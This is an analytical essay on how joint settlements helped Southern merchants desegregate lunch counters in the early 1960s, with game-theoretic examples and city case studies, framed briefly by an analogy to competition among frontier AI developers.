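# Joint concessions by rival firms, from Southern merchants to frontier AI developers

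## Why would a concession cost a firm less when its rivals make it too?

A joint settlement is an agreement in which competing firms make the same concession at the same time. In the early 1960s, merchants in a number of Southern American cities used joint settlements to desegregate their lunch counters. Many had refused to do it alone because they expected to lose white customers to stores that stayed segregated. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, face a broadly similar choice, since one that slows down for safety may lose customers, staff or a technical lead to competitors that carry on. Whether a joint settlement could help such a developer depends on why it helped the merchants, and therefore on how much a concession cost a store and who received the money the store lost.

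Variety stores, drugstores and department stores across the South ran lunch counters. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) describes how these stores invited Black customers to shop but forbade them to sit down and eat. The policy rested more on custom than on law, so managers were largely free to change it. Many counters belonged to national chains such as Woolworth, which had 2,130 stores across the country, according to the Civil Rights Movement Archive. On February 1, 1960, four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, began a sit-in, occupying seats at a counter that would not serve them. By mid-April students had started similar campaigns in more than 60 cities, usually with picket lines and boycotts as well. Of the 334 Southern cities that Biggs and Andrews studied, 90 had desegregated lunch counters by the end of 1961.

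### Disruption cost and concession cost

Joseph Luders, of Yeshiva University, explains results like these by looking at the targets of a protest rather than the protesters. In the *Conclusion* to his book on the civil-rights movement, Luders (2010) argues that the relative size of two costs generally predicts what a target will do. The disruption cost is what a firm loses while the pressure (boycott, sit-in, bad publicity) continues, and the concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand. Luders includes "actual or anticipated losses", so a merchant's fears count even if they are unfounded.

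*Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Turner and De Fazio, predicts how a target will respond based on its disruption and concession costs. A target gives way when its disruption costs are high and its concession costs are low, and resists when the reverse is true. If both are low, it follows local custom, and if both are high, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. A downtown merchant under boycott faced both costs if he expected to lose his white trade by giving in. Lowering his concession cost while the boycott continued would push him from vacillating towards giving way, and a joint settlement is one way to lower it.

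There is good evidence that disruption mattered. The sociologist Kenneth Morland visited three Texas cities in the spring of 1960. In San Antonio, he learned that a chain-store manager had told fellow merchants that business had fallen by 45 to 60 percent in some of the chain's stores where demonstrations had taken place. Morland (1960), in *Lunch-Counter Desegregation in Corpus Christi, Galveston, and San Antonio, Texas*, treats the speech as a turning point in the talks. Across the South, Biggs and Andrews estimate that an early sit-in made a city's odds of desegregating by the end of 1961 nearly five times as high, after accounting for the strength of local civil-rights organizations, the political climate and the local economy.

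Turner and De Fazio object that Luders leaves too little room for emotion and ideology. Their counterexample is William Craig, a minister in Northern Ireland in 1968. His two costs were both high, so by Luders's account he should have vacillated, but he steadily opposed the civil-rights movement and lost his post over it. The objection probably has less force for a chain-store manager who must answer for monthly sales than for a politician with a cause, but some Southern owners surely did care about segregation for its own sake. For them, conceding had a further cost that a rival's concession did not reduce.

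### Loss to rivals and shared loss

Suppose a store opens its lunch counter to Black diners and a white customer stops coming. She may eat at a competitor that still turns Black diners away, or she may give up eating downtown. The store loses the same sales either way, but if its competitors desegregated too, the store would avoid only the first kind of loss.

Part of the cost of a concession is the loss to rivals, which arises when customers leave for competitors that have not conceded. Other kinds of firm may lose staff or a technical lead instead. A merchant loses customers this way only if there is a segregated competitor within reach. If every lunch counter downtown desegregates on the same morning, customers who object have no other counter to go to, and this part of the cost falls to zero. A joint settlement does not reduce the shared loss, which remains even when every competitor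 concedes and includes the loss of customers who now eat at home and the owner's own discomfort.

Greensboro's merchants worried above all about losing customers to their rivals. *Competition and Discrimination in Public Accommodations* (Cook, Jones and colleagues, 2021) cites the chairman of the committee that tried to resolve the sit-ins there. He reported that managers feared losing so much trade to the city's segregated eating places that a profitable food department would start losing money. The paper builds a formal model on the same idea. The firms in the model are not prejudiced, but a fraction of white consumers are. Segregation is profitable in the model, and so persists, because a firm that serves everyone loses some of those consumers to firms that do not.

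To test whether customers' preferences constrained firms, Cook and colleagues counted the hotels listed in the *Green Book*, a directory of businesses that would serve Black motorists. They used white deaths in the Second World War, which changed the racial mix of local customers for reasons unrelated to local attitudes. A 1 percent rise in the ratio of Black to white consumers produced about a 2 percent rise in the ratio of non-discriminating to discriminating hotels. So customers' preferences constrained firms, at least in the hotel trade between 1939 and 1955. The result does not measure how many diners in Greensboro in 1960 would have left a desegregated restaurant for a segregated rival.

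Merchants feared a shared loss too. The economic historian Gavin Wright writes in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* that downtown businesses worried, both individually and as a group, that Black customers would drive away more affluent white ones. If the group as a whole expected to lose trade, it must have expected some of that trade to go somewhere other than to rival stores downtown. Even so, merchants evidently preferred to move together. O’Connor writes in his *Review of Gavin Wright’s “Sharing the Prize”* that once some counters had opened and others had not, civic leaders came to believe that their businesses would be worse off integrating alone and better off if all the local stores, restaurants and theaters integrated at once.

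### Ten invented stores

An invented example shows how much a joint settlement can save and why a store might still break it. Ten equal stores have segregated lunch counters, and a boycott costs each segregated store 8 units of trade. A store that concedes escapes the boycott but takes two other losses. The shared loss is 2 units of trade that leave downtown altogether. The loss to rivals is 10 units multiplied by the share of its nine rivals that are still segregated, and those rivals divide this trade equally.

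Each store ends at −8 if all ten refuse and at −2 if all ten concede, because no segregated rival then remains to take its customers. Every store is therefore 6 units better off if all concede. But a store that concedes alone loses the 2 plus the full 10 in trade and ends at −12, which is worse than enduring the boycott. A store that holds out alone after the other nine have conceded gains 10 units of their trade, loses 8 to the boycott, and ends at +2.

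Between these extremes the pattern is the same. Let *k* be the number of rivals that have already conceded. Each of them loses 10/9 of a unit to every store that is still segregated. The remaining store therefore gets

- −8 + 10*k*/9 if it refuses, and
- −2 − 10(9 − *k*)/9, which simplifies to −12 + 10*k*/9, if it concedes.

Refusing is better by 4 units at every value of *k*. A store's choice always moves 10 units of trade between it and its rivals, while conceding saves it only 6, the 8 it would lose to the boycott minus the 2 of shared loss. Most of the 10 is trade the store would lose by conceding when few rivals have conceded, and trade it could win by refusing when most have.

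This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A store that concedes loses 4 units on net, while its rivals gain 10 in total. The ten stores together are therefore 6 units better off, since the money the store loses to its rivals stays within the group. Every store would gain from an agreement to concede together, but each would have a reason to sign it and then keep its counter closed to Black diners.

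### When holding out becomes the worse choice

The calculation above assumes that the boycott costs a holdout (a firm that refuses to concede when its competitors do) the same 8 units however many others have conceded. That cost could rise with each concession, because protesters have a limited number of pickets and evenings, and once a store concedes they can send its pickets to the next one.

Now suppose the protesters can impose a fixed total of 80 units of cost, split equally among the stores that are still segregated. With ten segregated stores, each bears 8, as before. With six, each bears more than 13. Conceding is the better choice once the cost per holdout exceeds 12, which happens once four rivals have conceded. The table shows a single store's result under both assumptions.

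| Rivals that have conceded | Store concedes | Store refuses, boycott costs each holdout 8 | Store refuses, holdouts share a fixed 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −8 | −8 |
| 3 | −8.7 | −4.7 | −8.1 |
| 4 | −7.6 | −3.6 | −8.9 |
| 9 | −2 | +2 | −70 |

The stores are now in an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate provided that enough others do. Two outcomes are stable. If nobody has moved, no store wants to be first, and if everybody has moved, no store wants to go back. The difficulty lies in getting from one to the other. Five stores that moved together would be enough, since each of the five would see four rivals conceding and would have no wish to withdraw, and the remaining five would then find it cheaper to follow. (That is why it can matter whether a promise takes effect only after a stated number have joined.)

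The −70 in the last row is not realistic, because a boycott cannot take more trade from a store than the store has, and ten times as many pickets do not do ten times the damage. The argument requires only that the cost to a late holdout rise above 12. Something similar happened in San Antonio. Joske's, a large department store, opened its basement cafeteria but kept its more fashionable dining rooms segregated after most of its competitors had settled, and Morland reports that picketing followed.

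White customers' anger can produce the same kind of game in another way. Some of them may have had no strong wish to eat at a segregated counter but still been ready to punish the first store to desegregate. In this version, the boycott again costs each holdout 8 units, and the 10-unit loss to rivals falls only on the first store to move, shrinking to nothing as others follow. The first store still faces −12 if nobody joins it. The second store loses only the 2 units of shared loss if it concedes, but would end at about −6.9 if it refused, because its small share of the first store's customers would only partly offset the boycott. It therefore concedes, and so does every store after it. A manager could afford to go first only if certain that others would follow within days. If all the stores open their counters on the same day, none of them takes the 10-unit loss.

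Managers talked about this kind of anger. Biggs and Andrews relate that in Austin, the managers of Woolworth and Kress would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". One manager in Galveston told Morland that the white community would have been up in arms if he and the others had acted without the crisis that the sit-ins caused. Another, at a critical point in the talks there, offered to desegregate his lunch counter if the others would desegregate theirs, and mediators thought his offer changed the course of the meeting. The offer fits an assurance game but doesn't prove that he was in one, because a manager in a prisoner's dilemma could have made the same offer and then quietly kept his counter segregated.

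### Unequal stores, switching costs and mistaken beliefs

Real stores did not all face the same pressure. Biggs and Andrews note that the national chains felt it most, because they were visible and had reputations to protect outside the South, and that downtown businesses and those with many Black customers were also more exposed than others. In Greensboro, according to EBSCO's *Greensboro Sit-Ins*, the managers of the two stores the students had targeted would not desegregate unless other eating places did the same, and the city's restaurants had little sympathy for them. The restaurants' position fits the example. A business that no one is boycotting stands at 0 if everyone refuses and at −2 if everyone concedes, so it would lose from a joint settlement. Only firms whose disruption cost exceeds their shared loss gain from conceding together, and the firms under least pressure may be the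 ones that would take the others' customers.

The example also assumes that customers can easily switch stores. In practice people had habits, favorite clerks and charge accounts. After the Galveston counters opened, four customers closed their accounts at one drugstore and two at another, but in one case a husband telephoned to close the account and his wife came in the next day, apologized and reopened it. Such ties protect a store that concedes alone, at least for a while. They can also make a loss last, since a customer who has moved may not come back when the old store's competitors concede a month later. Conceding on the same day therefore matters more when lost customers are unlikely to return than when these ties keep customers from leaving.

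The merchants may also have misjudged their customers. The example assumes that a store conceding alone would really lose 10 units to its rivals, but a manager in 1960 had to guess. If he feared a loss of 10 and the true figure was below 6, he would have done better to concede alone than to endure the boycott. A joint settlement might have calmed his fear, but there was no real dilemma for it to solve. Luders (2010), in *The Calculus of Compromise*, gives a reason to suspect that managers overestimated the loss. Most white Southerners preferred segregation, but relatively few benefited significantly from it, and in most places no sustained opposition formed. Wright finds that stores which desegregated usually met a much milder reaction than they had expected. One of the managers in Morland's three cities said that most of their fears had been "creations of our own minds".

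Most of those managers had acted together, though, so the calm that followed doesn't show what would have happened to a store that acted alone. Morland found one exception, the manager of the Woolworth's in Corpus Christi, who began serving Black customers at his counter in 1958 without consulting anyone. He heard some complaints from other merchants and a few white customers but noticed no loss of business. The city had already integrated its schools and swimming pools with little opposition, so his experience is weak evidence of what a merchant in Greensboro or Atlanta had to fear.

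## How did Southern merchants arrange to desegregate on the same day?

Merchants who refused to desegregate often said they could not do it alone. In Chapel Hill, North Carolina, university students provided most of the restaurants' business and had called overwhelmingly for an end to discrimination against Black students. Three restaurants had already ended it. The other owners still refused, saying that "individually they were in no position to take any action", as the law professor Daniel Pollitt (1960) reports in *Dime Store Demonstrations*.

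Merchants in some cities were already acting together to stay segregated. When sit-ins spread across the South in February 1960, the managers of downtown stores in San Antonio met and agreed informally not to serve Black customers who demanded service, according to Morland. In Kansas City, protesters approached the department stores one at a time, and the managers all cited the local Merchants' Association's policy, according to O'Neill (2010) in *African Americans campaign for desegregation of department store eating facilities*. To reach a joint settlement in cities like these, somebody had to persuade merchants who already cooperated to desegregate together instead.

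### Knoxville's conditions

In Knoxville, Tennessee, arranging for merchants to desegregate on the same day took from March to July of 1960. The Knoxville Area Human Relations Council, a citizens' group that favored desegregation, recorded the talks almost day by day in *A Chronology of Negotiations Leading to Lunch Counter Desegregation in Knoxville, Tennessee* (1960).

Students at Knoxville College planned a sit-in for mid-February, but the college's president, James Colston, persuaded them to negotiate first. On March 1 Mayor John Duncan called together a committee of some 22 Black and white citizens, including ministers, educators, businessmen, officers of the Chamber of Commerce and three students. On March 21 the committee asked the merchants whether they would consider desegregating if a hostess controlled the seating and there was evidence of broad community support. The next day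 the executive committee of the Chamber's Retail Merchants Division accepted, on these conditions:

- Seven of the principal stores serving food had to take part.
- The program would run for a trial period of 60 days, and the merchants could declare a moratorium if there was trouble.
- The home office of any national chain had to approve.
- Nashville had to begin a similar program at the same time, and both cities would announce it together.

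This was a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if specified others act too. Its participation threshold, the number of firms that had to join before the promise bound any of them, was seven. Seven stores were apparently ready, and Colston told his students to expect official notice on March 24. They planned visits to schools and churches to urge people to cooperate with the merchants. On the 24th, the merchants told him and the mayor that nothing could be done. The chains' home offices felt too much pressure from the national situation and wanted more locally owned stores to share the responsibility.

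The mayor's committee tried to recruit local stores. On April 18 the variety store managers said they could not desegregate unless at least three downtown drugstores joined them, because the success of their stores, and even their own jobs, depended on the result. Two of the drugstores had refused, and one would join only if the others did. Four days later the druggists met and jointly decided against it. They agreed in principle, but said that desegregating would be "economically disastrous" unless other places that served food, presumably restaurants and cafeterias, joined too. The variety stores were now waiting for the drugstores, which were waiting for the restaurants, because every firm the committee tried to add had rivals that were not on its list.

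Duncan then tried to persuade the chains to go ahead without more local stores. In early May he traveled to New York with two Chamber officials and two students to meet executives of four variety chains. The executives refused to see the students, saying that others would then come from all over the country, and unofficial reports called the talks "disappointing". Managers in Knoxville needed approval from New York, but the heads of the chains publicly treated segregation as a local matter. The president of W. T. Grant told his stockholders that April, "Those are customs we can't change", and the president of Woolworth took a similar position in May, according to Stories of Struggle's *Sit-Ins And Boycotts*.

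### A truce without a date

By the middle of May the students had lost patience and begun sit-ins. On May 17 members of the mayor's committee visited the managers of the original seven stores, and five said they were willing to desegregate immediately. The other two, a variety store and a department store, were expecting a change of management.

The next day, the merchants asked for ten days without demonstrations, after which they would "consider implementing" a plan like the one Nashville had adopted a week earlier. The mayor telephoned one of them, who said that "consider" meant they would do it. To be certain, the committee wrote to the merchants that it would take "consider" to mean this unless they corrected it. During the ten days, the merchants replied that they had promised only to consider the plan. Their reply never reached the full committee, which did not meet again.

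Meanwhile the students asked for five days instead of ten, because the college year was about to end. The merchants would agree only if local stores joined, telling Colston they feared losing business to stores outside downtown. The major locally owned drugstores refused again. When the truce ran out on May 28, five stores were ready to desegregate if a total of seven would. The other two had not said yes or no, so the five did not go ahead. The students left for the summer two days later, believing the merchants had deceived them.

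Sit-ins resumed on June 9 and continued on weekdays until July 1. Several stores closed their counters, hecklers gathered, and a white youth struck a professor at Walgreen's. Several hundred people picketed Rich's, a department store, and the movement began asking Black residents to stay away from downtown. Early in July the protesters suspended their demonstrations after hearing that the merchants might meet. By July 8 the merchants had chosen a chairman, and five stores on Gay Street, the main shopping street, had agreed to open their counters. The merchants had originally asked for seven principal stores, and the deal reached seven by including two suburban stores belonging to one firm.

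The merchants still had to persuade their home offices, which might defer to local opinion. On July 12 the mayor and the Chamber convened a "Good Will Committee" of prominent white citizens, who formally asked the merchants to desegregate. The merchants agreed and sent their home offices the names of the committee members, along with a statement from local ministers, to show that the request came from Knoxville and had support there.

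The seven stores opened their counters to everyone on July 18. For the first ten days only two Black customers at a time would use a counter, and the protesters supplied a host or hostess to each store. They also ended the downtown boycott and asked white friends to eat at the counters. Within a week two outlying stores had desegregated on their own.

The biggest change between May and July was probably the cost of disruption to Knoxville's merchants, which rose with three weeks of sit-ins, closed counters and a boycott of the whole downtown. Much the same mayor, Chamber and plan had been available in March. Nashville's example came later, but the merchants already knew of it when they let the May truce expire.

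### Conveners, lists and dates

The settlements elsewhere had most of the same features: a closed list of firms, a common date, a convener both sides trusted, and an end to protest. This section includes Galveston with the larger cities because its managers wrote down their terms.

| City | Counters opened | Who brought the parties together | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | March 16, 1960 | White clergy, led by the Council of Churches | 7 downtown counters |
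| Galveston | April 5, 1960 | 11 white civic and religious leaders | 9 variety stores and drugstores |
| Nashville | May 10, 1960 | Black and white leaders in private talks | 6 variety and department stores |
| Knoxville | July 18, 1960 | Mayor and Chamber of Commerce | 7 stores |
| Houston | August 25, 1960 | A Black entrepreneur, a publisher and a store executive | 70 downtown stores |
| Memphis | February 6, 1962 | Black leaders and merchants in meetings | 29 stores of 10 companies |

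The person who brought the store managers together often didn't run a lunch counter. San Antonio's mayor and other officials preferred to stay out of the talks and urged the clergy to lead, Morland reports. The ministers invited the managers to a meeting, assuring them that the merchants would make any decision themselves and that nobody would publicize the meeting. In Galveston, the protesters' adult adviser suggested a white lawyer who had chaired a committee on school desegregation. The lawyer declined to see the managers alone and assembled a group that included three lawyers, four ministers, a clothing merchant and the owner of a radio and television station. In Corpus Christi, a competitor brought the managers together. After an NAACP leader complained to him, the manager of Kress called in the managers of Walgreen's, Grant's and Lichtenstein's, and all four agreed to desegregate.

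By September 1961, more than 40 Southern cities, including Dallas, Houston and Memphis, had set up committees to deal with the protests, according to *The Student Protest Movement* (1961) by the Southern Regional Council, a research group in Atlanta. Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi had no such committees, and the sit-ins had not desegregated any city in those states. Strong white opposition could have prevented both committees and settlements there, so this doesn't prove that committees produced settlements. Committees were not enough by themselves, since South Carolina had two but no desegregated city.

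In Galveston, the managers of Woolworth's, Walgreen's, Kress, McCrory's, Neisner's and four local drugstores worked out a detailed joint agreement on March 30, and every manager, mediator and member of the Black negotiating committee received a copy. The managers chose a Tuesday for desegregating because they expected the fewest customers that day. The agreement also covered policing, what each side would tell reporters, and what a manager could do if he thought too many Black students had gathered in his store.

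Memphis settled nearly two years later, when merchants could cite many more examples. A spokesman for the ten companies said that they wished "to move with the community" and named twelve other cities that had already changed, including Dallas and Atlanta, which had settled in 1961. Real Time 1960s, a digest of news from the decade, adds that most of the companies also desegregated their rest rooms and that officials had posted police nearby. By speaking jointly and naming other cities, the companies told white customers that no single store had led the way and that Memphis was following a pattern.

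### What the protesters gave

In most of these cities, Black customers agreed to limit their use of the counters at first. In Nashville, they came in small numbers at set off-peak hours during the first week, and the counters were open to them without restriction from the second. They placed simple orders, paid and left quietly, according to an account reprinted by the Southern Regional Council in *New South* (1960). In Galveston, the high-school students who had started the sit-ins stayed away from the counters for two weeks. San Antonio's managers asked Black leaders to have people "move slowly". These limits reduced the shared loss as well as the loss to rivals, because white customers who disliked the change would see little of it in the first days. Black customers, who had been turned away before, bore the whole burden of the limits.

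The protesters also gave up their demonstrations, and the timing was important. In San Antonio and Galveston they promised restraint in return for a fixed opening date. In Knoxville they had granted the May truce in return for a promise to consider, and the merchants could then wait for the students to go home. August Meier, who took part in the Baltimore demonstrations, explains in *The Successful Sit-Ins in a Border City* that students there refused a similar offer that spring, a two-week cooling-off period, because it would have lasted until after the Easter shopping season.

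The protesters in both Texas cities also agreed to leave holdouts alone for a month. Galveston's document named two drugstores, Romar and Seawall, that were not ready to join. For a month from April 5, nobody would hold sit-ins at these stores, boycott them or even try to eat at their counters. After that, the protesters would talk to the managers before doing anything else. San Antonio's managers got a similar 30 days for any store that needed more time, and Joske's used it.

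In the invented example of the ten stores, a truce like this makes holding out more attractive because the holdouts avoid the boycott. If Galveston's nine managers had been very afraid of losing trade to Romar and Seawall, they probably wouldn't have asked the protesters to spare those two stores. They may have worried more about being singled out, which the nine had already avoided by acting together. Or they may have thought a month was too short for customers to form new habits.

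### Press silence

Merchants generally wanted as little publicity as possible. One manager in Greensboro, where the counters opened in July 1960, said afterwards that he and the others had wanted to desegregate "quietly and without confusion". Galveston's managers feared that news coverage would attract extremists of both races, so they ruled out any publicity until the counters had opened. Even then, the press statement was not to mention avoiding violence. San Antonio's theaters had set a precedent there in 1959, when they agreed to admit Black customers on condition that nobody publicized it (Latimore, 2020, *Civil Rights in San Antonio*).

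In Nashville, the talks were secret and lasted for weeks, according to BlackPast's *Nashville Sit-Ins (1960)* (2016). Store managers and the local media then kept the agreement, the plan and the date from the public.

Houston went furthest. After holding a "No Shopping Day", students there turned to Foley's, a large department store, and three other downtown stores, according to Defender Network. Three men arranged the settlement that followed: Bob Dundas, a vice-president of Foley's; John T. Jones, the publisher of the *Houston Chronicle*; and Hobart Taylor, who had made his fortune in taxicabs and real estate. The University of Houston's *Civil Rights Campaigns (1955-1980, Section 7)* credits them with persuading seventy stores to desegregate and organizing a media blackout. ABC13 (2020), a Houston television station, describes a "gentleman's agreement" among the students, the NAACP, and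 city and business leaders to end segregation without news coverage.

All three Houston newspapers suppressed the story. TIME's *Blackout in Houston* reported heated arguments in newsrooms and among readers over whether a paper had any right to do that. Bullock Museum's *Ruth Stewart Letter to Foley's Department Store* dates the opening of Houston's counters to August 25, a Thursday, but the University of Houston describes a change made over a weekend.

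Houston's news blackout was possible because one of the organizers published a newspaper and the other papers went along. A blackout doesn't seem to have been essential, however. Knoxville's merchants published their decision six days before they desegregated, and in San Antonio cameramen were waiting at Kress when the first two Black men entered the cafeteria line. Merchants in both cities had other protection because clergy and civic leaders had publicly asked for the change or were about to praise it from the pulpit.

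Many stores also desegregated without any known citywide agreement. In the summer of 1960, executives of Kress, Woolworth and Grant told the US attorney general that they had desegregated lunch counters in 69 Southern cities, 70 percent of them without a sit-in and largely without publicity. The Southern Regional Council noted that none of the 69 was in the Deep South, so the chains presumably started where they expected the least resistance.

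### Cities where some stores moved first

Kansas City's department stores did not all desegregate on the same date. A committee of Black organizations began picketing five of them on December 19, 1958, during the Christmas rush. It suspended the pickets in February on condition that talks continue, while preparing a mass march in case they failed. On February 27, 1959, Macy's, Kline's and Peck's announced that they would desegregate their dining areas after an orientation program for Black customers. Women from the committee ran the sessions and scheduled the first diners so that they would not all arrive at once. O'Neill writes that the other two stores, the Jones Store and Emery, Bird, Thayer, waited two months and desegregated theirs when nothing had gone wrong.

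None of the three stores had to desegregate alone, and together they were a majority of the stores under boycott. The city was also less segregated than most of the South. By 1955 most of its public facilities and private businesses had desegregated, so a white customer who left Macy's in protest had fewer segregated places to go.

Baltimore, another border city, came closer to having a single first mover. When students arrived at its four main department stores one Saturday in late March 1960, Hochschild-Kohn's served them. Two of the others let it be known that they would desegregate if Hutzler's, the city's leading store, did. Three weeks after the downtown demonstrations began, the president of Hutzler's gave way, and both followed immediately. They were willing to act without a large group because they thought customers would accept Hutzler's example.

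Meier also learned that one of those two, the Hecht-May Company, had wanted the protest to spread. Students had at first picketed only its suburban branch, which the company said had lost a third of its retail trade. Its executives discussed the idea of demonstrations at all four downtown stores with the secretary of the Urban League, a civil-rights organization. The secretary then suggested this to the students, who did not know that the company favored it. Hecht-May would not desegregate before its competitors, but it was willing to see them picketed until they were ready to desegregate too.

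## Did desegregating together protect the stores from losing customers?

Almost every merchant who described his trade after a joint settlement reported losing little or none of it. These reports are weaker evidence than they look, because most reached the public through people who wanted other stores to desegregate, and few included figures. They also can't show that acting together protected the stores without a comparison to stores that acted alone.

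### What merchants reported, and to whom

In June 1960 the Southern Regional Council announced that merchants in eight cities with desegregated lunch counters had suffered no financial harm. Time's *Retail Trade* listed the cities as Austin, Corpus Christi, Dallas, Galveston, San Antonio, Nashville, and Winston-Salem and Salisbury in North Carolina. By September the council had counted 28 such cities and counties. It said that no merchant in them had reported losing business, and that the fears holding other places back were "largely illusory".

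The Council wanted merchants to believe this. It existed to promote better race relations, and its first report on the sit-ins had argued that segregation could last only through continuous coercion. Leslie Dunbar repeated that view on its behalf in *Reflection on the Latest Reform of the South*. The Council also reported very early. On June 6, Winston-Salem's counters had been open for less than two weeks and Nashville's for less than four. Three of the eight cities were the ones Morland had just visited, so his interviews and the Council's finding are probably not independent.

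Morland obtained one comparison of sales, from a Galveston druggist with 40 lunch-counter seats. The druggist compared his sales for April 1–19, 1960, with those for the same days of 1959. The lunch counter sold about as much as it had in 1959, and the rest of the store sold several hundred dollars more. But Easter fell on April 17 in 1960 and on March 29 in 1959, so only the 1960 period included Easter shopping.

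Merchants who reported no loss may also have been comparing their sales with a bad month. In Nashville the boycott had cost downtown stores an estimated 20 percent of their revenue, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Sit-ins, Nashville*. A store there could have lost many white customers in May and still had higher sales than in April.

Fred Harvey, the president of a Nashville department store, gave a figure that avoids this problem. After his lunch counters desegregated in 1960, customers closed 13 of the store's 60,000 charge accounts. The figure comes from *Integration Impact* (Tanner, 1963), a *Wall Street Journal* article that surveyed businessmen across the South and found that only a few had suffered lasting losses. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the article while President Kennedy was asking Congress to outlaw segregation in public accommodations. Harvey's figure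 suggests that the store lost few customers, though some could have kept their accounts open and shopped there less often.

The Justice Department counted 143 Southern and border cities where some businesses had desegregated in the four weeks to June 18, 1963. At the attorney general's request, the National Retail Merchants Association asked its members what progress they had made. In a letter printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce's *Civil Rights Public Accommodations* (1964), the association reported "substantial strides" by an overwhelming majority of members and concluded that a federal law was unnecessary. The letter contains no sales figures. Both the administration and the association had a reason to report smooth progress, because the administration wanted to show that desegregation worked and the association wanted to show that it was working without a law.

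### Businesses that lost trade

Some of the businessmen Tanner interviewed had lost customers, and one had gained them by refusing to desegregate.

| Business | Who desegregated with it | Reported effect on trade |
|---|---|---|
| Major hotels and motels in Dallas | One another | No lost business found at the 35 largest |
| Wit's End, an Atlanta nightclub | At most two other clubs | One white couple walked out and came back within two weeks |
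| Peachtree Manor, an Atlanta hotel | Apparently few or none | Down 15 percent, then only slightly down after a year |
| Star of the South, a Florida motel | Apparently none | Down about 50 percent at first, with Black guests soon making up much of the loss |
| Brownie Drug, Huntsville, Alabama | Most of the city's lunch counters | Down a bit for several weeks, then fully recovered |
| Walgreen's, Huntsville | None, since it held out | Lunch-counter sales up 12 percent in a year, then back to the old level |

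The clearest sign that desegregating stores lost customers to rivals comes from Huntsville. W. T. Hutchens, who managed three Walgreen stores there, refused to desegregate in July 1962, when most of the city's lunch counters did. The 12 percent gain came at a shopping center where his competitors had desegregated, so some customers did move to the holdout, as in the invented example of the ten stores. But if the gain came from several competitors of similar size, each of them lost only a few percent. Hutchens lost the added business the next year because, he said, "a lot of people have forgotten" his stand.

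The hotels' experience gives some support to the merchants' argument. Dallas hotels desegregated together and reported no loss, while the Peachtree Manor lost 15 percent after desegregating about a year before 14 Atlanta hotels announced that they would accept Black convention guests. One would expect this difference if joint action prevented a real loss, but the two cities differed in other ways, and the evidence is only what hotel men chose to tell a reporter. The Peachtree Manor's loss was also smaller than the 20 percent that Nashville's stores lost to the boycott. Hotels and department stores are different businesses, but the figures suggest that a merchant under a serious boycott could sometimes have done better by conceding alone.

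### The manager who asked nobody

The manager of the Woolworth's in Corpus Christi desegregated its lunch counter in November 1958 without consulting anyone, sixteen months before the city's four other large downtown lunch counters desegregated. White diners who objected could go elsewhere during those months, but the manager noticed no loss. In 1950, the owner of H. E. Butt, a grocery chain in the same city, ordered his managers to serve everyone at their counters after a Black customer complained to him in person, though by one account some managers took until 1952 to comply. Morland reports no sales figures for the chain.

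If every Southern store had been like that Woolworth's, merchants would not have needed a joint settlement, but there are reasons to think many were different. Only 7 percent of the city's residents were Black and about a third were Latin American. Morland judged that Galveston, where a third were Black, was more like other Southern cities. The store also desegregated so quietly that weeks later some Black customers were still standing to eat because they didn't know they could sit. White customers who hadn't heard about the change had no reason to stop shopping there. The manager had also chosen to go first, because he thought the old policy silly and unfair and was sure that desegregation was coming. A manager who expected to lose half his trade would not have tried it.

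The joint settlements provide better evidence against the merchants' fears, because most of them left segregated competitors in business. Galveston's settlement covered variety stores and drugstores. The managers wanted Black residents to answer "No" if reporters asked whether they would seek a similar agreement from cafes and restaurants. Restaurants in San Antonio and Corpus Christi also had yet to desegregate when Morland wrote. By May 1963, according to Justice Department counts that Biggs and Andrews cite, 204 cities had at least one desegregated lunch counter but only 141 had a desegregated restaurant. At least 63 cities therefore had a desegregated lunch counter but no desegregated restaurant.

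The Southern Regional Council's *Student Protest Movement* (1960) records that Greensboro's merchants, who feared losing trade to segregated restaurants, had rejected even a plan to integrate about two-thirds of their lunch facilities. White shoppers in Galveston could have walked from the drugstore to a segregated cafe, but apparently few did. Perhaps a restaurant was a poor substitute for a quick sandwich between errands, in which case the merchants had less to fear from restaurants than they claimed.

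### A real loss, a fear or a reason to wait

The evidence suggests that lunch counters lost a little business when they desegregated, and that the loss faded within about a year. Hotels and motels that desegregated early may have lost considerably more. Most merchants expected much larger losses, so a joint settlement probably did more to calm their fears than to protect their sales, though it may still be what made them act.

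Insisting on acting together could also have given merchants a respectable reason to delay. A student in Charlotte, North Carolina, said after the counters there opened that the merchants had probably expected the protest to "blow over as soon as school was out". Managers who wanted time could say they needed the consent of rivals or of a head office. The Corpus Christi manager told Morland that Woolworth let its managers run their stores as they saw fit, while variety-store managers in Knoxville said they needed approval from New York. Both accounts may be true, since a head office had more reason to interfere in a city that was in the news. But a store under boycott lost money by delaying, so stalling is a more likely motive where the pressure was still light, as it was in Knoxville before the June sit-ins.

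### What moved one city after another

Biggs and Andrews studied what made a city's merchants more likely to desegregate, but they did not measure sales. Their study covers 334 cities, each with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 nonwhite residents, in 14 states. Sit-ins took place in 66 of these cities between February 1 and mid-April of 1960, before the first desegregation they counted. Using lists kept by the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil-rights organization, they attribute a nearly fivefold increase in the odds of desegregating to a local sit-in. When they used the Southern Regional Council's list instead, the increase was almost sevenfold.

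Sit-ins in other cities also raised a city's odds of desegregating, and their effect weakened with distance, although it disappeared when Biggs and Andrews compared only cities within the same state. From August 1960, they could also test whether desegregation itself spread. A city as close to already desegregated cities as Covington, Kentucky, would desegregate at about four times the rate of an otherwise identical city about as close as Tallahassee, the median city. This effect held within states but had disappeared by the summer of 1961.

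Stores may have copied their neighbors to head off protests or to follow a new norm, as Biggs and Andrews interpret the pattern. They may also have learned that desegregated stores nearby were keeping their customers. Something like this happened in Galveston. An Anti-Defamation League official who had just spent several days in San Antonio told the mediators that no store there had run into difficulty, and Morland believed this had reassured the merchants.

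Fear of white retaliation probably mattered too. A city's odds of desegregating by the end of 1960 were about five-sixths lower if it had a group that organized resistance, such as a White Citizens' Council. The effect was weaker and statistically uncertain when Biggs and Andrews used the Southern Regional Council's list. A merchant in a city with such a group had more reason to expect a white boycott than one in Corpus Christi, where the local Council was weak.

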